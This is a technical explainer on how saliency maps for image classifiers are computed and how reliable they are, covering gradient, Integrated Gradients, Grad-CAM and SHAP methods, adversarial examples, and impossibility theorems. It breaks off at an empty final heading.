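# Saliency maps for image classifiers and their use in detecting adversarial inputs and auditing face recognition for bias

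## How saliency maps are computed

A saliency map, which many researchers call an attribution map, gives each pixel or region of an image a score for how much it mattered to a model's output. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap, with higher scores shown brighter. The best-known methods for computing these maps date from 2013 to 2019, when neural networks became the standard tool for image recognition and nobody could explain a given answer by reading a network's millions of weights.

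Engineers have since tried saliency maps on two practical problems. The first is detecting images that someone has deliberately altered to make a model misclassify them, since the map of an altered image may look different from the map of a clean one. The second is auditing face recognition systems, which make more errors on some groups of people than on others. A map might show which parts of the face contribute to those errors. How useful a map is for either purpose depends on what its numbers measure. Different methods can produce quite different maps for the same image and model, each correct by its own definition.

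### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the list has 150,528 numbers. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one number for each class it can recognise.

The function consists of layers, each a fairly simple calculation on the output of the layer before. In a convolutional network, the type for which researchers designed most saliency maps, the layers slide small filters across the picture. Each filter yields a feature map, a grid whose numbers are large wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A ReLU usually follows, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The final layer gives each class a raw score, its logit. A formula called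 the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of a class = exp(its logit) / (sum of exp(logit) over all classes)

The class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If there are two candidate classes and the logit for "dog" is 2.5 higher than the logit for "cat", the probability of "dog" is about 92%.

If S is the logit of the class under study and xᵢ is the value of pixel i, the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ is the rate at which S changes as xᵢ changes and all other pixels stay fixed. If the derivative is 0.3, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers and gives the derivatives for every pixel in a single backward pass. To compute a saliency map, engineers hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the image,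 rather than holding the image fixed and differentiating with respect to the weights, as they do in training.

### The gradient map and gradient times input

The list of all these derivatives is the gradient, and the plainest saliency map consists of nothing else. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. There the size of a weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives. For a colour image they took the largest absolute value among the three channels:

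gradient map at a pixel = max over red, green and blue of |∂S/∂x|

A high value marks a pixel where a small change has a large effect on the score. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and to some extent they do. In a 2013 object-localization contest, the researchers combined the maps with a segmentation algorithm and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network had learned only from class labels, not object locations.

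The saliency map depends on whether one differentiates a class's logit or its probability. The probability of "dog" rises when the logits of other classes fall, so a map of the probability mixes evidence for a dog with evidence against the other classes. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits for this reason when they generated synthetic images typical of a class.

Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's own value gives a different map, gradient times input:

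score of pixel i = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. It is meant to measure how much each pixel contributes to the score, whereas the gradient alone measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel. In a linear model, gradient times input measures contribution exactly, because wᵢxᵢ is what pixel i adds to the score.

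*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes two side effects of the multiplication. A pixel with the value 0 gets a score of 0 however the model uses it. If 0 encodes black, no map of this type can highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the model recognises the ball. The product also copies edges from the photograph into the map, so a map's sharpness may come from the photograph.

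### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Both maps fail when a feature has already done all it can. The standard example, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is a network with a single input and a single ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function equals x when x is below 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the output is 1, and it would be 0 if x were 0, so the input is responsible for the whole output. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0, which leaves both maps blank. This problem is called saturation, and it occurs when a feature has a large effect on the output but small changes to the feature have none.

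Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which an inactive ReLU makes the gradient zero. Their small network has two inputs and outputs 0.5 when both are 0 and 0.1 when both are −1, yet both derivatives are 0 in the second case. Their remedy, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and divides the difference in output, here −0.4, between the inputs, with a third going to one and two thirds to the other.

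Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, keeps ordinary derivatives and collects them along a path. One chooses a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image, adding up the derivatives on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the model's output for the class, which Sundararajan and colleagues take to be a number between 0 and 1, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. For the example above with baseline 0, the point on the path is 2α. The derivative is 1 while 2α is below 1, which is the first half of the path, and 0 afterwards, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2 − 0, gives 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). The scores of all pixels always add up to the difference between the outputs at the image and at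 the baseline.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. With five steps, the example needs the derivative at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The derivative is 1 at two of these points and 0 at the other three, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8, which is too low. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%, and they advise users to check the sum of the scores and add steps if it is inaccurate.

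The choice of baseline is harder to check. A black baseline makes xᵢ − x′ᵢ equal to 0 for every black pixel, so Integrated Gradients, like gradient times input, gives the black ball an attribution of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues say that an image of pure noise would also work as a baseline, but they prefer black, partly because it can give cleaner pictures of edges. A cleaner-looking map is not evidence that black is the right way to represent missing input for a given model.

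### Smoothing and guided backpropagation

Raw gradient maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the background for no visible reason. Smilkov and colleagues say they are unsure how to interpret this scatter. It may accurately show what the network does, in which case removing it makes the map look better but less faithful. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which a map shows what the model used, as opposed to what looks plausible to a person.

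Their own conjecture is that the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. They moved from one image to a copy that a person could not tell apart from it, and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The network classified every image on the path correctly, while the derivatives swung widely. If these swings mean nothing, an average over the neighbourhood should be more informative than the value at one point. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image n times, computes a map M for each noisy copy and averages them:

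SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise), with noise of standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They chose these figures by eye, since they had no correct map to compare against. The same averaging also works with other gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients.

SmoothGrad does not fix saturation. In the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, a noisy copy has a nonzero derivative only if the noise pushes x below 1, which practically never happens with a σ of 0.2. The noise can also push pixel values outside the permitted range, for example when a pixel is already nearly white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range copies and reports proportions of this "inherent noise" as high as 12.6%.

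Guided backpropagation gets a clean picture by changing the backward pass itself. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes the signal back wherever its input was positive on the way forward and blocks it elsewhere. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a further condition, that the signal coming back must be positive too:

signal passed back = incoming signal × [forward input > 0] × [incoming signal > 0]

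Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The aim was to exclude neurons that lower the activation under study, and the resulting maps are sharp, with recognisable eyes and outlines. But the quantity is no longer the derivative of any function. Springenberg and colleagues call it an "imputed" version of the gradient. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that it is one of several maps that fail basic tests of whether they depend on the trained model.

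### Grad-CAM

All the maps so far work at the level of pixels. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, works on the feature maps of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one. By that depth the filters tend to respond to parts of objects, and the grid still preserves roughly where in the picture each part is. Call the k-th feature map Aᵏ and its number of cells Z. The first step is to give each feature map a weight, the average derivative of the logit over its cells:

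αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The second is to add up the feature maps with these weights and drop whatever is negative:

Grad-CAM map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

Suppose that for the class "dog", a feature map that responds to fur has a weight of 0.5 and one that responds to wheels has a weight of −0.2. A cell where the fur map is 2 and the wheel map is 1 gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. A cell where the fur map is 0 and the wheel map is 3 gets −0.6, which the ReLU changes to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes, and they found that the saliency maps located objects less well without it.

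The Grad-CAM map is coarse. For VGG-16, a widely used network from 2014, it has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image, and software stretches the grid to fit the picture. But the map depends strongly on the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer", while guided backpropagation gives almost the same picture for both. On a standard test of locating objects with VGG-16, the error rate for the top class was 56.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with the gradient map, a real but modest difference. Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply the stretched map by guided backpropagation to recover fine detail. The product, called Guided Grad-CAM, has the same weakness as guided backpropagation.

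### Maps made by hiding parts of the image

Perturbation maps measure the effect of large changes to an image, rather than the tiny changes that derivatives describe. They are made by hiding part of the image, running the model again and recording how much the output changes. This requires no access to the inside of the model. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) covered one portion of a picture after another to find the parts that mattered for classification.

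Leave-one-out does this for single features. With f for the model's probability for its chosen class, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, write it as

score of pixel i = f(x) − f(x with pixel i set to a reference value such as 0)

In the saturation example, this gives the correct score, 1 − 0 = 1, because setting x to 0 moves it out of the flat region. However, leave-one-out can miss inputs that are redundant. For example, if a model outputs max(x₁, x₂) and both inputs are 1, hiding either one leaves the output at 1. Both inputs therefore score 0, even though together they account for the whole output. Similarly, if a face recogniser can work with either eye alone, hiding one eye at a time would wrongly suggest that it uses neither.

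SHAP deals with redundancy by hiding features in every possible combination. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Let M be the number of features, T a set of features that does not include i, and v(T) the expected output of the model when only the features in T are known. Then

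φᵢ = Σ over all T of [ |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(T with i added) − v(T) ]

Weighting by the factorials averages each feature's contribution over all orders in which the features could be revealed one by one. In the max example, whichever input is revealed first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in half the orders, so each gets ½.

A network cannot run on an image with missing pixels, so the hidden features need replacement values. Lundberg and Lee define v(T) as an average over the plausible values of the hidden features given the visible ones. This average is hard to compute, and the usual shortcuts are to treat features as independent of each other or to fill in average values. The number of combinations also doubles with every feature, so software groups neighbouring pixels into patches called superpixels. Even 15 superpixels have 32,768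 combinations. Kernel SHAP, the approximation that Lundberg and Lee propose, runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the estimated scores. The weights are largest for combinations that hide nearly everything or nearly nothing. With 15 superpixels, a combination that shows only one gets about 1,700 times the weight of a combination that shows seven.

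Another example, which Sundararajan and colleagues use to compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley values, shows how much the scores depend on how they are defined. The model is min(x₁, x₂), the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller along the whole path. The Shapley value gives ½ to each. Leave-one-out gives 1 to each, since hiding either input reduces the output to 0. All these scores are correct under their own definitions, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over another "somewhat subjective".

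Score-CAM combines hiding with the feature maps of Grad-CAM. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, had noticed that the Grad-CAM weights could be misleading. In one of their pictures, the feature map over the animal's head had the highest weight of the three they compared, yet showing the network only that region raised the score the least. Score-CAM does away with the derivative. It stretches each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the region where the feature map is active remains visible. The weight comes from the score of the masked image:

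gain of feature map k = S(image × mask k) − S(baseline image)

A softmax over all the gains turns them into weights that sum to 1. As in Grad-CAM, a weighted sum followed by a ReLU then produces the saliency map.

Wang and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 images by blanking out half the pixels, guided by the map, and measuring how much the network's score fell. The average drop was 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM (a smaller drop is better). Score-CAM would be expected to do well on this test because it chooses its weights in nearly the same way, by masking the image and reading off the score.

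All perturbation maps may also mislead because an image with a grey square or scattered black pixels is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may drop for that reason, even if the hidden pixels mattered little.

### Maps in use in 2025 and 2026

The methods above are still the everyday toolkit. Captum, an open-source library for the PyTorch framework, includes the gradient map, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, occlusion and Kernel SHAP. What has changed is the model underneath. Many image models are now vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers and let the patches exchange information through a mechanism called attention. Most of the maps carry over, some of them with adjustments:

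| Map | Runs of the network for one image | On a vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map, gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Unchanged |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward | Unchanged |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 forward and backward | Unchanged |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | Poor fit: the rule needs ReLUs, and most vision transformers use a smoother function |
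| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | Needs the patches put back into a grid |
| Leave-one-out | 1 forward for each hidden pixel or region | Unchanged, often with whole patches hidden |
| Kernel SHAP | 1 forward for each sampled combination | Unchanged, often with patches as features |
| Score-CAM | 1 forward for each feature map | Needs the patches put back into a grid |

For transformers, saliency maps can also be computed from attention, which consists of explicit weights between patches. Attention rollout, a method from 2020, multiplies these weights through the layers to trace the output back to the patches. Later variants weight the attention by gradients so that the map depends on the class. Attention weights alone are an incomplete guide because an input can also influence the output by other routes, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 about language models.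 Vision transformers have such routes as well, since each layer also processes every patch separately.

### The same derivative as a weapon

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the model assign that label to x + r while keeping all pixel values within the permitted range. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard or impossible to see. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

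Their search took many steps. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that one step is often enough. Let J be the loss, the quantity that training makes small, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

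new image = x + ε × sign(∂J/∂x)

The derivative of the loss is made of gradient maps before the removal of their signs. For a model with two classes and the usual loss, the minus logarithm of the probability P of the correct class, the chain rule gives

∂J/∂xᵢ = (1 − P) × (∂S_wrong/∂xᵢ − ∂S_correct/∂xᵢ)

An attacker runs the same backward pass as an analyst who wants a saliency map. The analyst keeps the size of each derivative and discards its sign, while the attacker keeps only the sign. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack made one of Goodfellow's networks misclassify 89.4% of the images by changing pixel values by a quarter of the range from black to white (ε = 0.25).

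A linear model shows why small changes to many pixels can change a classification. Suppose the model takes 50,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker uses the gradient to change each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises a class's score. Each change adds only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, but together they add 5. If the class trailed its only rival by 2.5, with a probability of 8%, it now leads by 2.5, with a probability of 92%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the score by about 0.02.

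*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculates exactly where a network's behaviour changes from one linear piece to the next. It reports more of these changes in the direction of the adversarial attack than in random directions, although the attack still works. This counts against the simple form of Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. It also means that the linear approximation behind the gradient map can break down over a distance as short as that between a clean image and its adversarial copy.

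### Measures of error

Researchers judge a detector of adversarial examples by its detection rate, which is the share of attacked images it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless images it flags. Both rates are needed, since a detector that flags every image has a perfect detection rate. When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than detections. If 100 out of 100,000 images are attacks, a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 95 attacks and 999 harmless images.

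Most detectors give each image a score and flag those above a threshold, so the detection and false alarm rates depend on the threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked image above a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. A detector with a good AUC can still have a poor detection rate at the low false alarm rates that a working system needs. Performance also depends on whether attackers know about the detector. Those who do will adapt to it, so tests against attackers who don't are weak evidence of how well it works against those who do.

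In face verification, a system decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face. A network turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person, and the system accepts the pair if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so researchers have to fix the threshold before comparing groups of people. Verification has no class logit to differentiate, so researchers have had to adapt saliency maps to the similarity between two pictures.

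## What mathematics proves about saliency maps

Nobody knows which pixels a deep network used, so researchers cannot check a saliency map against the right answer. Some have instead tried to prove properties of the maps. A proof holds for every network that meets its conditions, but those conditions are sometimes narrower or more unusual than the situations in which people use the maps.

### The axioms behind Integrated Gradients

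Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every experiment they could think of had the same flaw. When a map did badly, they could not tell whether the map was wrong, the model was behaving oddly, or the altered test images had confused it. So Sundararajan and colleagues wrote down properties that a reasonable method should have and looked for a method with all of them. Integrated Gradients has the following:

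- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), as already described.
- Sensitivity: if image and baseline differ in one pixel only and the outputs differ, that pixel gets a nonzero score. A pixel on which the function does not depend gets 0.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same map, whatever their internal structure.
- Linearity: the map of a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their maps.
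- Symmetry: if swapping two pixels never changes the output, and they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The gradient map violates sensitivity, as the saturation example showed, but it satisfies implementation invariance because a derivative depends only on the function the network computes. DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance because it replaces derivatives with ratios of differences. The chain rule does not hold for these ratios in general, so two networks that compute the same function through different layers can get different scores.

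Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only methods that add up derivatives along a path from baseline to image satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the second half of sensitivity, and that only the straight path preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, also qualify. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the claim about paths is false as stated. The proof of that claim came from economics, where F is the cost of a project and the inputs are the participants' demands. In that setting, higher demand never lowers the cost, and nobody pays a negative share. Image models have no such restriction, so methods that use paths that double back can also satisfy the axioms.

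Take F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (0.5, 1). The straight path gives each variable a score of 0.25. Another path first raises x₁ to 1, then raises x₂ to 1, then lowers x₁ to 0.5. On this path x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets −0.5. The scores still add up to 0.5, as completeness requires, but x₁ has a negative score even though the function never falls when x₁ rises. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom that forbids negative scores in such cases. Researchers have since found other sets of axioms that lead to the straight path, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the class of permitted methods in advance.

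Even a sound uniqueness theorem would not single out one saliency map, because Integrated Gradients satisfies the axioms with a black, white or noisy baseline, and the maps differ. Completeness on its own is very weak, since a method that gives every pixel an equal share of F(x) − F(x′) is complete. None of the axioms covers how the model would respond to a small change in the image, which is usually what the user wants to know. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, call the axioms necessary and desirable but warn that they may not be enough for a meaningful explanation.

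### Adding the same function to every logit

Implementation invariance also does not specify which function counts as "the model". Most maps are computed from a logit rather than a probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) showed in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this choice can greatly change the map.

Suppose a classifier has three pixels and two classes, with logits 2x₁ and x₂. Now add 10x₃ to both. The softmax gives

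probability of class 1 = exp(2x₁ + 10x₃) / [exp(2x₁ + 10x₃) + exp(x₂ + 10x₃)] = exp(2x₁) / [exp(2x₁) + exp(x₂)]

The factor exp(10x₃) cancels, so the two classifiers assign the same probabilities to every possible image. Their derivatives with respect to (x₁, x₂, x₃) compare as follows:

| What one differentiates | Original | With 10x₃ added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit of class 1 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 10) |
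| Logit of class 1 minus logit of class 2 | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| Probability of class 1, where it is 90% | (0.18, −0.09, 0) | (0.18, −0.09, 0) |

In the gradient map of the logit, the third pixel now looks five times as important as the first, although it has no effect on any decision. Any differentiable function could replace 10x₃, so the map can be made to look like anything. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not keep a shared term small. A vendor could also add one on purpose before an audit to make the map highlight the eyes and nose. Integrated Gradients has the same problem when applied to a logit, because it is linear and so adds the shared term's map to the original map.

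I think differentiating a different quantity avoids the cancellation trick. The trick does not affect logit differences or probabilities, as the table shows, or the loss that attackers differentiate. But the derivatives of a probability shrink towards 0 when the model is confident, and a logit difference requires the user to choose a rival class for comparison.

Srinivas and Fleuret's second construction also affects saliency maps computed from the loss. It adds a ripple, ε sin(mx), with a tiny height ε and a very high frequency m. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while a derivative can change by 10. This objection is weaker than the first because the two models differ slightly, and averaging over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, would remove most of the ripple.

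### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the encoding of the image and left the logits alone. Their first network read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Their second read the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0. To compensate, they adjusted the constant b in each neuron of the first layer. If the input shifts by m and the neuron has weights w, then

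new b = old b − w·m

and every neuron has the same activation as before. The two networks have the same weights and give the same answer for every digit.

For a single neuron with weight 2 and b = 0, a white pixel produces 2 × 1 + 0 = 2 in the old encoding and 2 × 0 + 2 = 2 in the new one. The derivative is 2 in both. But gradient times input changes from 2 to 0 for a white pixel and from 0 to −2 for a black one, so the map moves from the digit to the background. Integrated Gradients gives the same map for both encodings if the baseline is black in each, and different maps if the baseline is the number 0 in both.

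The researchers then added or subtracted a different amount at each pixel, chosen so that the gradient times input map would show a cat. The digit stayed legible and the network still classified it as before, but the cat appeared in the map. The cat also appeared in the Integrated Gradients map when the baseline was uniformly black.

In fair defence of Integrated Gradients, if one shifts the baseline along with the image, x − x′ and the map both stay the same. But the experiment shows that one cannot treat a particular number as "no signal" without regard to how the software prepared the image. Kindermans and colleagues say that suitable normalisation of the data would have undone these shifts, though it would not protect against every transformation.

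The gradient map and guided backpropagation both pass this test. Given what guided backpropagation computes, passing is only weak evidence in a method's favor.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed a convolutional network with random weights, consisting of one layer of filters, a ReLU, and a final layer that computes the logits. Such a network has learned nothing, so a faithful saliency map should look like noise. They proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever class the map is meant to explain.

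The proof follows the signal back to one small patch y of the image. Each filter w contributes a copy of itself to the map, multiplied by the weight that connects it to the logit. Two conditions decide which filters take part:

1. The forward ReLU admits only filters that respond to the patch, those with w·y > 0. Random filters point in all directions and average to zero, but the ones with w·y > 0 all lean towards y. Their average is a multiple of y itself.
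2. The extra rule in guided backpropagation admits only positive connecting weights. Every copy therefore enters with a plus sign, and the sum over filters is a scaled copy of the patch.

Putting the patches together reproduces the picture. The ordinary gradient does not meet the second condition because its connecting weights are positive and negative equally often. The copies therefore cancel and leave random noise, as they should for an untrained network.

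The effect is strong when the filters are small. If they cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, on the order of 1,000 filters are enough to bring the estimation error below 0.1. In a network without local filters, the researchers could not get a comparable picture even with 70,000 hidden neurons.

For trained networks the argument is less rigorous. Trained filters respond mainly to edges and certain other patterns, so patches without them drop out, leaving a partial reconstruction that resembles a line drawing. Nie and colleagues also observed in VGG-16 that the signals from different neurons of the first fully connected layer produce nearly the same picture, which would explain why the class makes so little difference. When they altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby" (a fur hat), the gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly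 changed. This single example suggests that guided backpropagation maps may be poorly suited to detecting attacks.

### What complete and linear maps cannot tell

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of saliency methods, users cannot safely infer from a pixel's high positive score that brightening the pixel raises the output, or even that the output responds to the pixel. Many users would make one or both of these inferences.

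A model with one pixel is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the pixel's value 0.5, and consider three models that behave differently between 0.4 and 0.6:

| Model | Output between 0.4 and 0.6 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0 | Complete score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | x | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Falling | 1 − x | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Between 0 and 0.4, each model follows a straight line from its value at the baseline. Completeness requires the score to be f(0.5) − f(0), so all three models get 0.5. Changing a model's output at 0 could give it any other score without changing its behaviour near 0.5. Linearity extends the construction to many pixels. In the theorem, linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, each pixel's score is the score of its own function.

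The theorem has two conditions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which a black image nearly always does. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in a chosen way near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Then, for any rule that reads the score and decides between, say, "rising" and "falling",

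(worst-case chance of being right about a rising model) + (worst-case chance of being right about a falling model) ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1.

Integrated Gradients and the usual version of SHAP are complete and linear, so the theorem covers them. It does not cover the gradient map, SmoothGrad applied to gradients, or LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for slightly altered copies of the image. It also does not cover Grad-CAM, Score-CAM or guided backpropagation, since their scores do not add up to a difference in outputs. A separate result shows that the gradient map reliably separates pixels that matter from pixels that do not, provided the changes are small enough. How small depends on the model, and the changes that interest an auditor, such as a different hairstyle, are not small.

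The theorem is a worst-case result, so saliency scores may be more reliable for networks trained on real photographs than for the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of three collections of small images and changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range. They tested whether the scores predicted the direction of the change in output and identified the pixels to which the output was most sensitive. On images, every method performed close to chance, including the gradient map, SmoothGrad and LIME. On tables of data with a handful of features, these three sometimes did much better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Changing a single pixel seldom affects an image classifier's output much, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whole regions such as an eye or a mouth.

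Their alternative is to test the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. This answers the user's question, but it can take a lot of computation. They calculate that it would take roughly 20,000 runs to find out whether 5% changes to ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This figure assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change.

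*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and suggests scoring groups of features together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers features that carry nearly the same information, as the two eyes in a photograph of a face often do. Equally accurate models may then rely on different features, and no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete at once. The proof is four lines long, and a formal version has been verified with the proof checker Lean. For an audit, the result means that a ranking of facial features from one network may not hold for another network with the same accuracy.

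### Why adversarial training produces cleaner maps

Adversarial training defends against adversarial examples by training the network on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make by changing each pixel by at most ε. Researchers noticed that, as an unintended side effect, networks trained this way have sparser gradient maps, with most derivatives near zero and the rest concentrated on the outlines of objects.

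Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, start from a way of rewriting the training objective that is exact for certain loss functions:

adversarial loss = ordinary loss + ε × variation

The variation is the largest harmful change in the output that an attacker can cause within the budget ε, divided by ε and averaged over the training images. When ε is small, the fast gradient sign method is the strongest attack, and the variation at an image becomes the sum of the absolute derivatives, Σ|∂f/∂xᵢ|.

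Penalising the sum of the absolute derivatives favours a few large derivatives over many small ones. In the linear model with 50,000 weights of ±0.01, that sum is 500, so changes of 0.01 per pixel moved the score by 5. A model with weights of about 0.22 on just 100 pixels has about the same sum of squared weights, but its absolute weights sum to about 22, so the same attack moves its score by only about 0.22.

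Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes. As the data and the number of neurons grow, and ε and the usual penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates, the best networks approach a classifier that has the lowest possible loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises a combination of the average sum of absolute derivatives and a measure of complexity. The proof does not cover deep networks, or the original form of adversarial training with the loss that engineers normally use. But experiments with deep networks agree with it. Adversarial training made the derivatives smaller and sparser on both CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and the much larger ImageNet, even at small budgets that left accuracy about the same. Stronger weight penalties did not make the derivatives sparser, and neither did training against attackers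 limited in the overall (Euclidean) size of the change instead of the change per pixel. This is good evidence that the sparsity comes from minimising the sum of absolute derivatives.

Adversarial training makes saliency maps cleaner but not more faithful, because it changes the model. The noisy map of an ordinary network and the sparse map of an adversarially trained one are both exact derivatives, each of its own network. The sparse map may still be more useful, since the derivatives of a network that varies little around an image are less likely to change over a short distance. But someone who has deployed the ordinary network cannot use the sparse map as a substitute, because it describes the adversarially trained network.

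Srinivas and Fleuret trained one network normally and another with a penalty on the size of its gradient, a method closely related to adversarial training. They then deleted the pixels that each network's gradient map ranked as least important and tested how well the normal network still classified the images. It did better with the penalized network's map than with its own. Their explanation is that gradient maps partly reflect what typical images of a class look like, and that the penalty strengthens this effect. If so, the penalized network's map did well because both networks rely on the object. That map would not help find a shortcut, a feature such as a watermark that happens to predict the label, if only the normal network had learned it.

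## Tests that scramble the model or its labels

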